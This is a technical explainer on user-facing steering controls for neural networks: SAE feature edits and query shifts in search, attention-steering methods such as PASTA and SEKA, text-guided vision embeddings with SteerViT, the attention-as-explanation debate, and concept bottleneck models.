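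Kang and colleagues first searched without changing any features. They measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score over all queries. A query scores 1 if the first relevant document is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. The table shows the results with 128 active features for MS MARCO and several tasks from a second benchmark, BEIR.

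| What the system searches with | MS MARCO | BEIR |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 0.3605 | 0.3699 |
| Reconstructed embeddings | 0.3455 | 0.3407 |
| SAE features | 0.3306 | 0.2981 |

Searching with reconstructed embeddings lowered the score by about 4% on MS MARCO and 8% on BEIR, while searching with the features themselves lowered it by 8% and 19%, respectively. A shift or clamp can avoid the loss by adding only the decoded change to the original query, but reweighting features in both items requires comparing the features directly.

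The loss depends partly on the scoring formula. *Latent Terms* (2026) scores SAE features with BM25, a keyword search formula that gives more weight to rare terms. This could beat the same model's ordinary embedding similarity, even though the SAE was trained without search data. Such a formula is probably worth trying before a builder gives up on reweighting features.

Kang and colleagues then amplified features in two experiments. In the first, they took the feature that each query activated most and raised it in the documents known to be relevant. The mean reciprocal rank rose to 1.0, the maximum, but this is a weak test of control because it marks the relevant documents before the search. In the second, they changed the query instead, raising the feature that its relevant documents activated most. Accuracy improved at first but fell when the change was about twice the features' typical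 values. Users don't know the relevant documents in advance, so neither experiment shows that their own adjustments would make a search more accurate.

Their case studies are closer to real use. They chose questions that documents could answer from two angles, amplified a feature for one angle, and counted how many of the top five documents were related to it. For the question "What is the primary focus of a university education?", amplifying a feature for jobs and salaries raised the count from 2 to 3, and amplifying one for learning and growth raised it from 3 to 5. Across the ten features they report, with two embedding models, the total rose from 16 to 39 out of 50, though one feature, for healing and vitality, had no effect.

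Amplifying a concept can return more documents about it but worse answers to the question. For a question about what shapes people's decisions when buying eyewear, amplifying a feature for eye health raised the number of documents with that feature from 1 to 5. The document shown for the feature was from someone asking what time of day to have an eye exam, which fits the feature's label but doesn't answer the question.

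Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE on embeddings of 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences. Its reconstructions captured about 93% of the variation in the embeddings. For a query about updated safety guidelines for heavy machinery operators, they clamped a feature for industrial safety to zero. The top result fell to ninth place, and sentences about changes in regulations rose in the ranking.

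Shin and Kim describe four such cases but don't report retrieval accuracy before or after the change, so their study doesn't show how the control affects accuracy. They also compare the original query with one that the SAE has both reconstructed and clamped, so the reconstruction alone may have reordered some results. A fairer baseline would be a reconstructed query with no features changed.

Clamping a concept's feature doesn't exclude items that contain the concept. In one of Shin and Kim's cases, the query was about breaking the record for the longest jump, and they set a feature for jumping to zero. Most of the new results were about other sports, but a sentence about Mike Powell, the world record holder in the long jump, stayed in fourth place. Image A in the earlier example likewise kept a similarity of 0.6 after the clamp. A user who must not see a concept at all needs a filter that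 removes items in which the concept exceeds some level.

People can also steer a text search by rewriting the query, which needs no SAE. O'Neill and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 questions, half about machine learning and half about astronomy, using embeddings of scientific abstracts. For each question, they set one of the query's features to zero and raised an unrelated one to a value of up to 5. For comparison, a language model rewrote the question to make the same change in words. Another language model then looked at the old and new results and tried to pick the changed features from five options.

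When the edited query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original, the SAE edits led to about 20% higher accuracy than rewriting. This result supports feature controls, though the study used only features whose labels had predicted their activity very well. It also measured whether the results changed as intended but did not check whether they still answered the question. Today's language models may be better at rewriting than those from 2024, so builders have reason to repeat this comparison before training an SAE.

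### Choosing a strength

The same value of α can be a nudge in one system and a drastic change in another. If a query has length 1 and is perpendicular to v, a shift of 0.5 turns it by about 27 degrees. If the query has length 10, the same shift turns it by less than 3 degrees. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) deals with this problem in language models, whose activations vary greatly in length between layers. It makes the shift a fraction of the activation's own length:

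h′ = h + α‖h‖v

The study tests α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and a given value means the same thing in every layer and model. This formula is the same as an ordinary shift when embeddings are scaled to length 1, as they already are in many search systems.

Even with this scaling, equal movements of a slider don't have equal effects. For a query perpendicular to v, shifts of 0.5, 1 and 2 reduce the similarity to the original query to 0.89, 0.71 and 0.45, and raise the similarity to the concept's direction to 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89. At the far end of the slider, the concept influences the search much more than the user's own image does.

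SAE features need their own scale because their activities can be much larger than 1. To steer a picture of a police car towards the concept of Germany, Zaigrajew and colleagues raised the Germany feature from 0.3 to 20 and then to 30. The original picture remained the closest match, but its distance from the query grew with each increase. They interpret this as a sign that large changes reduce an embedding's coherence.

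The builder can make the scale more meaningful by computing every stored item's score on the concept and letting the slider run between, say, the 5th and 95th percentiles. Moving the slider would then clamp the query to a level that real items reach. A pathologist who set it to the top would be asking for glands as fused as those in the most fused 5% of the collection. Results could still be poor, because a level that is common overall may be impossible when combined with the query's other features.

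### Queries unlike any real item

SMILY returned look-alikes when pathologists moved its slider too far. *Why Steering Works* (2026) offers an explanation for a similar problem in language models. It assumes that real activations lie in a small part of the activation space, so small shifts stay near them but large ones produce activations unlike any from the model's training. The model's general ability then declines.

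A straight path between two points that a model produces can pass through points it wouldn't normally produce. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a straight line between two days cuts across the middle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight paths with paths that follow the curve, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Following the curve moved the model's answers smoothly from one day to the next and kept them closer to its unsteered answers than straight paths did. A slider that moves along a straight line is therefore a poor choice for concepts that form a cycle, such as seasons or times of day.

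Activation length also matters in language models. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates turning an activation towards a concept from changing its length. Turning accounts for most of the change in meaning, but at high strengths, keeping the length fixed can make the text much worse. In one high-strength setting, making activations 1.2 times as long worked best. Cosine similarity search avoids this problem because the query's length does not affect the ranking.

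Shifting a query too far can be harder to notice in a search system than in a language model. An over-steered language model produces visibly broken text, but a search system returns real, normal-looking images however strange the query is. A simple warning sign is a drop in the similarity of the best match. If the closest image usually scores about 0.9 but scores only 0.5 after a shift, the query is probably in a part of the space with no real items nearby, and small errors in v could change which images come first.

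### Plotting change against preservation

A builder can choose the slider's range by running a set of typical queries at several strengths. At each strength, they measure how much more of the target concept the results contain and how much else has changed, then plot one against the other. A good range ends where further movement adds little of the concept but keeps changing the rest. Guinot and colleagues used plots like this to compare ways of steering music searches. Comparing two methods at the same α would be misleading, because one may move the query further.

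Similarity to the original query is an easily computed measure of preservation, but O'Neill and colleagues point out that a low value isn't necessarily bad, because any successful change to a query reduces it. It also can't show whether the search lost the gland shape or only the inflammation that the user wanted to remove. Measuring other named properties of the results takes more work but is usually more informative.

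Measurements of the target attribute can also mislead if they count results that show it on the wrong object. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) has a vision-language model judge whether each result shows the requested attribute on the right object, so a grey car in front of a red house wouldn't count as a red car. The study also scores how relevant the results are to the full query, with more weight on those near the top. Together, these scores would catch this error.

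### Correcting for entanglement

Suppose two concept directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.6, for example v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), so that a shift of 1 along v₁ also raises the second concept's score by 0.6. To leave the second concept alone, we subtract the part of v₁ that lies along v₂:

v₁ − 0.6v₂ = (0.64, −0.48)

This direction is perpendicular to v₂, so moving along it doesn't change the second score. But adding this vector to the query raises the first score by only 0.64. Dividing it by 0.64 gives the corrected shift (1, −0.75), which raises the first score by exactly 1. Its length is √(1 + 0.5625) = 1.25, so the query has to move 25% further for the same change in the target concept's score.

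For directions with a cosine similarity of ρ, the corrected shift has a length of 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is about 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and about 7 when ρ is 0.99. The correction adds little length when concepts overlap slightly, but when they overlap heavily it moves the query far and worsens the problem of unreal points.

Several concepts can stay fixed at once. If the matrix V has the concept directions as its columns and the list t gives the wanted change in each score, the shortest suitable shift is

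V(VᵀV)⁻¹t

In the example, t = (1, 0) again gives (1, −0.75). The method keeps only the score along v₂ constant, so v₂ should measure the second concept well. This is often a reason to use a classifier's direction for v₂.

Overlap also affects clamps. Suppose v₁ and v₂ are SAE features with a dot product of 0.6, and the encoder scores each feature by its dot product with the embedding. If the second feature has an activity of 5 and someone sets the first to zero, the decoded embedding still contains 5v₂, so the encoder would give the first feature a score of 0.6 × 5 = 3. O'Neill and colleagues instead tried repeatedly adjusting the features until the encoder's output was close to the requested values.

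Another approach is to correct the directions themselves. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, learned CAVs for 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities. When they generated pictures of faces with the "necktie" CAV added, some faces also gained a moustache or glasses. They then refitted all the CAVs together, with a penalty that grows as the directions become less perpendicular. The new CAV added neckties with much less effect on the rest of the face.

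The published pictures show only a few faces, but a second experiment measured the side effects. The researchers added a timestamp to 40% of the photographs of blond people and almost none of the others, so that a network would learn to use it as a sign of blond hair. They also added white boxes to about half of the photographs with timestamps but only about a tenth of the others, which made the CAVs for timestamps and boxes overlap. Removing the original timestamp CAV from the network's activations helped only slightly on photographs with timestamps and sharply reduced accuracy on clean ones. When the researchers used the corrected CAV instead, the network did well on both.

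After their directions were made perpendicular, most of the CAVs detected their concepts about as well as before, but some got worse, and "Young" got worse by the most. When the penalty was too strong, detection became much worse on average. In the extreme case, the fitting produces directions that are perfectly perpendicular but have little to do with the concepts. Builders should check the accuracy of each concept, since the average can be good even when one slider no longer works.

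### When concepts belong together

The cosine similarity between two directions doesn't show why they overlap. In the celebrity photographs, the directions for neckties and moustaches overlap because both are common in pictures of men. A person can easily put on a tie without growing a moustache, so correcting for the overlap makes sense. "Smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" also have similar CAVs, but because smiling lifts the cheeks and often opens the mouth. Correcting for that overlap would mean adding a smile while holding the cheeks and mouth still, a combination that hardly exists in real faces.

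Fused glands and the cancer's grade also belong together, as do electric guitar and rock to a lesser extent. Corrections are most useful when two concepts appear together because of how someone collected the examples, and most harmful when one concept is part of the other or causes it.

The stored items can help a builder decide. If the collection has many images with fused glands but no inflammation, a search that raises fusion alone can find matches. If it has hardly any, the corrected query will return unrelated images. The builder then has to ask an expert whether such tissue is impossible or just missing from the collection, because the count would be low either way.

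Erogullari and colleagues let the builder set a separate penalty for each pair of concepts, so that "smiling" and "high cheekbones" can stay related while "necktie" and "moustache" move apart. In a search tool, it may be better to leave some of these decisions to the user. A pathologist could tick a checkbox labelled "keep inflammation the same" to turn the correction on for one search, and untick it if the results looked strange.

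## Changing what a network attends to

A search slider that shifts the query acts after the network has processed the image, so it can only use information that the embedding kept. If the embedding of a kitchen photograph holds almost nothing about the fruit bowl on the counter, no shift can recover what the bowl looked like. Controls inside the network can affect what information reaches the embedding or, in a language model, the answer. To use such controls, a user can mark a stretch of text, name a concept that the builder has tied to particular attention heads, or type a description of what to look for in an image.

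### Raising the weight of marked text

Suppose someone gives a language model a long prompt and highlights one sentence. To make the model draw on that sentence more, a builder can raise its attention weights. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, and since

e^(score + ln α) = α × e^score

adding ln α to a position's score multiplies its weight by α before softmax renormalises the weights to add up to 1. Three positions with equal scores each have a weight of 1/3. If we double one of them by adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to its score, the three are in the proportion 2 : 1 : 1, and the weights become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

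Because of the renormalising, a factor of 2 raised the weight by only half. In general, a weight of p becomes

αp / (1 − p + αp)

When α is 100, a sentence with 1% of the attention gets about 50%, while one that already has 90% can gain little. If the user marks every position, α cancels out and the attention stays the same.

The rule also preserves the ratios between word weights within the marked sentence. If two marked words have weights of 0.08 and 0.02, the first still has four times the weight of the second after both are multiplied by 100. Adding 1 to the finished weights instead would give 1.08 and 1.02, making them almost equal.

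### PASTA

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, used this idea in a method called PASTA, short for Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach. PASTA lowers the weights of the unmarked positions. In the chosen attention heads, a weight A becomes

- A / C for a marked position
- αA / C for an unmarked position, with α between 0 and 1

where C makes the weights add up to 1 again. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.01, which has the same effect as multiplying the marked weights by 100. A smaller α therefore means more emphasis, the reverse of most sliders. They advise against setting α to 0, because the chosen heads would then lose the rest of the prompt entirely.

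PASTA's performance depends heavily on which heads it steers. Steering every head of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, made it do worse on one task than no steering. The researchers suspect that the marked text crowded out other information the model needed. To find better heads, they took 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, steered one head at a time and ranked the heads by the resulting accuracy. PASTA uses only the heads that rank near the top for every task, and it worked best with roughly 50 to 150 of them.

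In two of the four test tasks, the model had to follow an instruction at the end of a biography, either to give the person's occupation in JSON, a standard data format, or to replace "he" and "she" with "they". In the third, it had to give a person's occupation, which only the first sentence stated. In the fourth, it received an old fact and a new one that contradicted it. The researchers marked the instruction, the first sentence or the new fact. Without steering, LLaMA-7B's average score was 67% with an ordinary prompt and 73% with three worked examples in the prompt. With PASTA, it was 95%. PASTA's average was 86% when the researchers chose the heads without using the task being tested, which is a better guide to what users would get on a new task.

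These averages hide a case where PASTA did not preserve the model's accuracy. With PASTA, the older model GPT-J produced valid JSON 92% of the time, up from 29%, but the JSON contained the right occupation only 19% of the time, down from 25%. The model followed the marked instruction more closely but made less use of the biography, which it needed for the answer. When given three worked examples instead, it produced the right occupation 73% of the time.

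### SEKA

PASTA also has a practical drawback, because it edits the table of attention weights. For a prompt of 4,000 positions, that table has up to 16 million entries per head. Fast implementations of attention, such as FlashAttention, save time and memory by never storing the whole table. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, get around this by changing the keys of the marked positions before the model computes any scores. Their method is called SEKA, short for Spectral Editing Key Amplification:

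k′ = k + gPk

The matrix P picks out the part of the key k that lies along certain learned directions, and the number g, called the gain, sets how much of that part to add back to the key. With g = 1, that part doubles and the rest of the key stays the same.

To learn P, Li and colleagues had a language model write pairs of unrelated sentences with a question about each. For example, one sentence says that a portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds. They recorded the keys for "capital" in three situations: after a question about what the manager allocates, after an unrelated question about a climate model, and with no question. For each head, they computed a cross-covariance matrix, which shows how strongly each number in the keys without a question varies with each number in the keys after the relevant question. Singular value decomposition breaks this matrix into perpendicular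 directions, ranked by strength. P keeps enough of the strongest directions to cover a chosen share of the total strength.

SEKA also uses the keys that followed the unrelated question to choose which heads to steer and to learn a second matrix. It steers only the heads whose keys differ enough between the relevant and the unrelated question, most of them in the middle and later layers. The second matrix has its own gain but seems to matter little, since the researchers set that gain to zero in 12 of their 15 tuned settings.

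The calculation of P does not directly compare relevant keys with irrelevant ones, so P's strongest directions could include ones along which all keys are large, relevant or not.

### When a positive gain lowers attention

PASTA always raises the total weight of the marked text in the heads it steers. SEKA doesn't guarantee this. The change in a marked position's score is

g (q · Pk) / √dₖ

where q is the query of the position being updated. If q · Pk is negative, a positive gain lowers the score. Suppose keys have two numbers, P keeps only the first, and the marked position's key is (1, 1). With g = 0.5, the key becomes (1.5, 1). For a query of (1, 2), the dot product rises from 3 to 3.5. For a query of (−1, 2), it falls from 1 to 0.5. The same setting can therefore draw one part of the text towards the marked sentence and another part away from it.

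The tuned settings suggest that this matters in practice. For the language model Gemma-3-12B, the best gain on the pronoun task was −0.5. A variant called AdaSEKA, which blends four versions of P to suit each prompt, had negative gains for this model on two of the three tasks. Either a negative gain raised attention to the marked text, or the model did better with less attention to it. A builder who offers a "more attention" slider based on SEKA should test each model at several settings and measure the attention weight on the marked text.

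### How well highlighting works

Li and colleagues repeated three of PASTA's tasks on newer models. The table shows the scores for two of them. The PASTA scores are the best from three ways of choosing heads, and "random directions" means SEKA with random directions in place of the learned ones.

| Model and task | No steering | Asterisks around the text | PASTA | SEKA, random directions | SEKA |
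|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, new fact | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 96.1 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, occupation | 76.1 | 80.6 | 86.3 | 87.3 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, pronouns | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 98.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, new fact | 45.3 | 48.7 | 68.3 | 63.1 | 98.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, occupation | 91.3 | 92.9 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 93.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, pronouns | 93.9 | 95.8 | 68.5 | 47.3 | 97.7 |

SEKA's largest gains are on the new-fact task, where the "facts" are often false. One prompt says that the basketball player Kevin Garnett is now a professional baseball player, and the model scores a point if it assigns a higher probability to "baseball" than to "basketball". A high score shows that users can make a model's answers match a sentence they highlight, not that the model has become more accurate. In the occupation task too, the highlighted sentence contains the answer, so someone has to know where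 the answer is before highlighting can help.

Random directions worked nearly as well as SEKA's learned ones on Qwen3-8B, so most of the benefit there came from choosing suitable heads and enlarging the keys. The learned directions made a large difference on Gemma-3-12B, where random ones halved the pronoun score.

The pronoun scores come from a stricter measure than PASTA's. Under PASTA's measure, an empty answer got full marks because it contained no unchanged pronouns. The new measure also includes how much of the original text survives. By this measure, PASTA with its original way of choosing heads cut the score of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 93 to 47. Some of PASTA's early success on this task may therefore have come from the model leaving out text.

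Marking text with asterisks works better now than it used to. In 2023, it cut LLaMA-7B's rate of valid JSON from 60% to 19%, but it helped on every task with the two models in the table. It requires no access to the model's internals, so it makes sense to try it first.

Highlighting can also help language models use information in the middle of a long text, which they tend to miss. Li and colleagues gave models 30 passages, one of which contained the answer to a question. When they applied SEKA to roughly the 5th to the 25th passage, accuracy for answers in the middle rose substantially. When they applied it to all 30, the problem got slightly worse. Highlighting every passage still has an effect because SEKA changes each key by a different amount, rather than multiplying all the weights by a common factor.

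SEKA's clearest advantage is speed. On prompts averaging about 4,400 positions, Qwen3-8B took 0.55 seconds per prompt without steering. SEKA added 0.03 seconds and PASTA 1.03 seconds. When processing ten prompts at a time, PASTA needed 23 gigabytes of extra memory, while SEKA needed almost none.

### Scaling the heads tied to a concept

Highlighting works when the user can point to the relevant text. Someone who wants a model to stop replying in French has no specific passage to highlight, because the language is a property of the whole text. *From Concepts to Components* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2025) starts from a concept and looks for the attention heads associated with it.

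Each head adds a list of numbers to the activation at every position, which researchers describe as writing to it. The search method, SAMD (Scalable Attention Module Discovery), takes a vector for the concept, such as an SAE feature's direction or a difference in averages. It runs examples of the concept through the model and computes the cosine similarity between the vector and what each head writes. The heads with the highest average similarity form the concept's module. A second method, SAMI (Scalar Attention Module Intervention), then multiplies whatever these heads write by a number s:

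new activation = old activation + s × (chosen heads) + (other heads) + (feed-forward part)

The rest of the layer, the feed-forward part, processes each position separately. An s of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the chosen heads' output, and −1 subtracts that output instead of adding it.

For French, Su and colleagues used an SAE feature of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and about 100 texts that strongly activated it. They chose five of the model's 208 attention heads, all in its later layers, and asked the model 3,188 questions in French. It normally replied in French 85.35% of the time, but only 1.66% of the time with s = −1. Steering with the SAE feature itself, at the best strength found in a search, reduced this to 3.98%.

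This is strong evidence that the five heads affect the language of the reply. It provides less evidence about preservation, because the test measured only which language the replies were in, not whether they answered the questions.

Su and colleagues also tried the method on a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For each label, they chose three heads and varied s between −1 and 1. Negative values cut accuracy on the chosen label to as low as 0%. Accuracy also fell on some other labels, and the researchers suggest that similar categories were affected most. The drop on the chosen label is less surprising than the result for French, because the concept vector here is the list of weights the network uses to compute the label's score. Reversing the heads that write along that vector lowers the score almost by definition. The network may still have detected the object,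 such as a tabby cat, in its earlier layers.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so selecting heads by it can favor those that add little of the concept. Suppose the concept's direction is (1, 0), one head writes (0.1, 0) and another writes (3, 4). The similarities are 1 and 0.6, so SAMD ranks the first head higher, although the second adds 30 times as much of the concept. Scaling the second head, however, would also scale the 4, which has nothing to do with the concept. Comparing dot products as well as similarities would at least show a builder how much of the concept each head adds.

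### Where a head looks and what it writes

SAMI changes the outputs of the chosen heads but not their attention weights. Changing s can still shift attention weights in later layers, because those layers receive different activations. PASTA and SEKA instead change how much a head draws on each position, and leave the values at those positions unchanged.

*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes an idealised head that makes the difference easy to calculate. Let cᵢ be the amount of a concept at position i, measured by a dot product with the concept's direction. The head's attention score between positions i and j is γcᵢcⱼ, so positions with a lot of the concept attend to each other. The head then writes λ times the attention-weighted average of the c's along the concept's direction. Thus γ controls where the head attends, and λ controls how much it writes.

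Suppose three positions contain 2, 1 and 0 of the concept, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.5. For the middle position, the attention scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weighted average of the concept amounts is about 1.58, so the head adds 0.79 of the concept. Doubling γ changes the weights to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the head adds 0.93. Doubling λ instead doesn't change the weights, and the head adds 1.58.

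Raising γ can't push the average above 2, the largest amount at any position, so the head can't add more than 1. Raising λ has no such limit. Changing attention weights is therefore gentler within a single head, because it only redistributes what the input already provides. Scaling can push activations well outside their normal range, and a negative s produces a result that no set of attention weights could.

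Real heads are messier than this, but in every model they studied, Goldberg and colleagues found heads that partly fit the description for each concept. They also found that a concept shows up most reliably in a few positions with very high scores. In one set of photographs, at most about 40% of the patches labelled with a concept stood out clearly from patches in images without it, but most images containing the concept had at least one patch that did. This suggests combining the two kinds of control. A user could name a concept, and the system could find the few highest-scoring positions and raise their attention weights, as if the user had marked them.

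### Describing what to look for in an image

It's often easiest to say in words what matters in an image. *Steerable Visual Representations* (Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerViT, which lets a user do this. It builds on DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer whose embeddings mostly reflect the most prominent thing in a picture. If a photograph shows a cat in a living room with a remote control, the embedding mostly reflects the cat and hardly reflects the remote.

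SteerViT adds new attention layers to every other block of the network. In these layers, each patch of the image supplies a query, and the words of the description supply the keys and values. Researchers call this cross-attention, because one kind of input attends to another. A gate controls how much of the result enters the patch's activation:

new activation = old activation + tanh(ωβ) × (cross-attention output)

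Here β is a number that each new layer learns, and ω is a setting from 0 to 1 that users can change after training. The function tanh is 0 at 0 and levels off towards 1 as its input grows. Training starts with β at 0, so at first the network behaves exactly like DINOv2. Ruthardt and colleagues kept the original weights fixed and trained only the added parts, about 21 million parameters, to predict which patches belong to a described object. They used 162,000 images with 2.28 million descriptions.

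The gate's effect isn't proportional to ω. If a layer has learned a β of 2, tanh gives 0.96 at the full setting and 0.76 at half, so half the setting keeps about four-fifths of the effect. A slider for ω would change the effect most near the bottom of its range.

### Finding the fruit bowl

Ruthardt and colleagues tested whether a description could bring out a minor object. They took 100 photographs of each of six kinds of scene and used an image generator to make five versions of each photograph, each with a different added object, such as a fruit bowl in a kitchen. Given one kitchen with a fruit bowl, the system had to find a different kitchen with a fruit bowl among 495 candidates. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. DINOv2 succeeded 43.7% of the time, and SteerViT, given a short description of the object, succeeded 96.0% of the time.

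Giving SteerViT a description of the wrong object lowered its accuracy by 48.3 percentage points, to about the level of plain DINOv2, so the improvement came from the words and not just the extra training. A similar test was much harder on ordinary photographs without added objects. SteerViT's first result was right 25.4% of the time, compared with 9.6% for DINOv2 and 18.7% for a system designed for the task.

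A second test joined four photographs into a square and examined the attention weights in the last layer. The researchers ranked the patches by how much attention they received from the position that summarises the whole image, then measured how well this ranking separated the named object from everything else. A perfect ranking would score 100%. DINOv2 scored 14.3%, as expected for a model that can't be told which object to find, and SteerViT scored 50.2%. The matrices that compute the attention weights were unchanged. The description changed the weights by changing the activations going into those matrices.

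SteerViT's main drawback for searching is that the network must receive the description while it processes the image. In the fruit bowl test, the system encoded every candidate with the same description it used for the query. A search engine that stores embeddings in advance, as SMILY does, would have to reprocess its whole collection for each new description.

There may be a way that takes less computation. The simplest alternative, adding the description's embedding to finished image embeddings from a network such as CLIP, improved accuracy by a negligible 0.02%. But a version of SteerViT trained to bring in the text only after DINOv2's last layer still reached 93.3%, which suggests that Ruthardt and colleagues go too far in concluding that text added after encoding can't steer the features. The patches evidently keep enough information about the fruit bowl, even though the summary of the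 whole image mostly loses it. A search engine could store the patch activations and run only the added layers for each description, but it would need much more storage.

Bringing the text in early mattered more for telling similar objects apart, such as one mug from another. With detailed descriptions, the early version scored 58.1% and the late one 36.6%. The wording also made a large difference. Given just the word "mug", SteerViT scored 27.9%, slightly below DINOv2's 29.6% with no description. It therefore helps to describe the features that distinguish the desired object, because a general word can hide them.

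### Choosing the gate setting

At a setting of 0, the embedding is DINOv2's own, and at 1 the description has its full effect. Ruthardt and colleagues measured how well the embeddings worked for finding named objects and for general tasks, such as recognising breeds of dog and outlining objects. The best trade-off was at 0.6, where the embeddings slightly outperformed DINOv2's on the general tasks while still responding strongly to the description. The same setting worked best for another network, SigLIP, so 0.6 is a reasonable starting point.

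This is weaker evidence of preservation than it looks, because the researchers gave SteerViT a helpful description for the general tasks, such as "dog" when the task was to recognise breeds. A user who types "fruit bowl" may also need the embedding to keep information about the kitchen. Testing whether it does would mean describing one object and measuring how well the embedding still identifies the others.

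### Whether attention weights explain outputs

Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether a heat map of attention weights explains a network's output, so comparing heat maps from before and after an adjustment may not be a reliable way to judge these controls.

Jain and Wallace give an example in which changing a network's attention barely affected its prediction. The network classified a scathing film review as negative and put most of its attention on the word "waste", which seems to explain the verdict. The prediction stayed the same when they moved the attention to other words, above all "was". Even shuffling the attention weights at random typically changed the prediction by only 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1.

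If two positions hold the same value, the network's output is identical whether their weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. The networks in the study mostly read the text in both directions before applying attention, so the activation at "was" could already contain information from "waste". A comparison in the study supports this explanation. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and a gradient-based measure of each word's importance averaged about 0.37 in networks that read in both directions, and about 0.65 in simpler networks that processed each word separately.

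In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the weak correlations but reject the argument from alternative weights. They hold that attention provides one possible explanation among several, so finding a second set of weights doesn't refute the first. They also showed that some of the tasks were poor tests. When they made all the weights equal, the score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The network hardly needed attention for that task, so it's no surprise that changing the weights made little difference. For predicting diabetes from hospital records, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

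Their best evidence comes from moving the attention weights into a simpler network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with the weights the original network had learned. It scored only 0.700 with weights from a network trained to make the same predictions while attending to different words. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter, even if other weights can produce the same output.

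*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides rely mainly on experiments, and it cites a review that found the answer depends heavily on the task. That seems right. Attention weights are a useful clue to what a network uses, but a heat map alone can't establish why the network produced a particular output.

### What the dispute means for controls

The dispute is about interpreting attention weights, while a control sets them. PASTA and SEKA show that setting the weights can change the output a great deal, at least in well-chosen heads, but Jain and Wallace's results show that it can also have no effect. A heat map that highlights the marked sentence confirms that the control changed the weights, but only the output can show whether that change had any effect.

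Turning down the attention on a sentence is an unreliable way to make a model ignore it, because other positions may already contain information from that sentence, and attention heads that weren't adjusted can still draw on it. Deleting the sentence from the prompt is more reliable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detaching attention weights from the parameters that compute them also applies to controls such as PASTA, which impose weights from outside. If a steered network answers correctly after someone marks the key sentence, this shows that the sentence was sufficient for the steered network. The unsteered network may have reached its usual answers in some other way.

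Making a model attend more to certain words doesn't always help it use them better. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) steered attention by changing the case of letters. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, capitalizing the answer's words within lower-case text raised their share of attention by about 2 percentage points and accuracy by 1.85 points. Writing them in alternating upper and lower case raised attention more, by up to 2.8 points, but lowered accuracy by as much as 2.9 points. In another model, the drop in accuracy reached 14 points.

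Alternating capitals also make words harder for a model to recognise, so the loss of accuracy may come from the spelling and not from the extra attention. The gain from capitals may not carry over to ordinary use, because the researchers chose which words to capitalise using the benchmark's answers, which a user wouldn't have. Still, the study shows that attention and accuracy can move in opposite directions, so tuning a control for the largest shift in attention could make the answers worse.

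## Models that compute their output from named concepts

The controls described so far act on networks not trained to use named concepts, so the network may barely use the direction a builder finds. The alternative is to train a network to predict the concepts first and compute its output from those predictions. A user can then correct a predicted concept and get a new output. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this design its present form, although simpler versions for recognising faces and animals date from 2009.

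### From input to concepts to output

One of their models grades osteoarthritis in X-rays of the knee. Radiologists had given each X-ray an overall grade from 0 to 3 and had scored ten signs of the disease, such as bone spurs and a narrowed space between the bones. The first part of the model, g, takes in an image x and predicts the ten concept scores, ĉ. The second part, f, takes in only those scores and predicts the grade, ŷ:

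ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Suppose a simplified model has two concepts, scored from 0 to 1, and f computes the grade as 2 × narrowing + 1 × spurs. For one X-ray, g scores narrowing at 0.4 and spurs at 0.8, so the grade is 1.6. A radiologist sees that the apparent spur is an artefact and changes its score to 0. When f runs again, the grade falls to 0.8.

Koh and colleagues point out that a concept doesn't have to cause the outcome. If swelling helps to predict arthritis, correcting the swelling score can make the model's grade more accurate, even if reducing the swelling would do nothing for the disease.

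There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the radiologists' concept scores. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

error in the output + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With a small λ, the network can improve its output by letting the concept scores drift away from what their names mean.

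### What corrections achieve

On the X-rays, the joint and sequential models had a typical error of 0.42 grades, slightly better than an ordinary network's 0.44. Replacing two predicted concepts with the radiologists' scores cut the error to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues also built models that identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The ordinary network got 17.5% of the bird photographs wrong, the joint model 19.9% and the independent model 24.0%. Correcting concepts helped the independent model most, probably because its second part had learned from true concept values.

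The concepts also made the bird models rely less on the background. When the researchers pasted the birds onto backgrounds that did not match those in training, the ordinary network's error rose to 63%, compared with 48% for the joint model.

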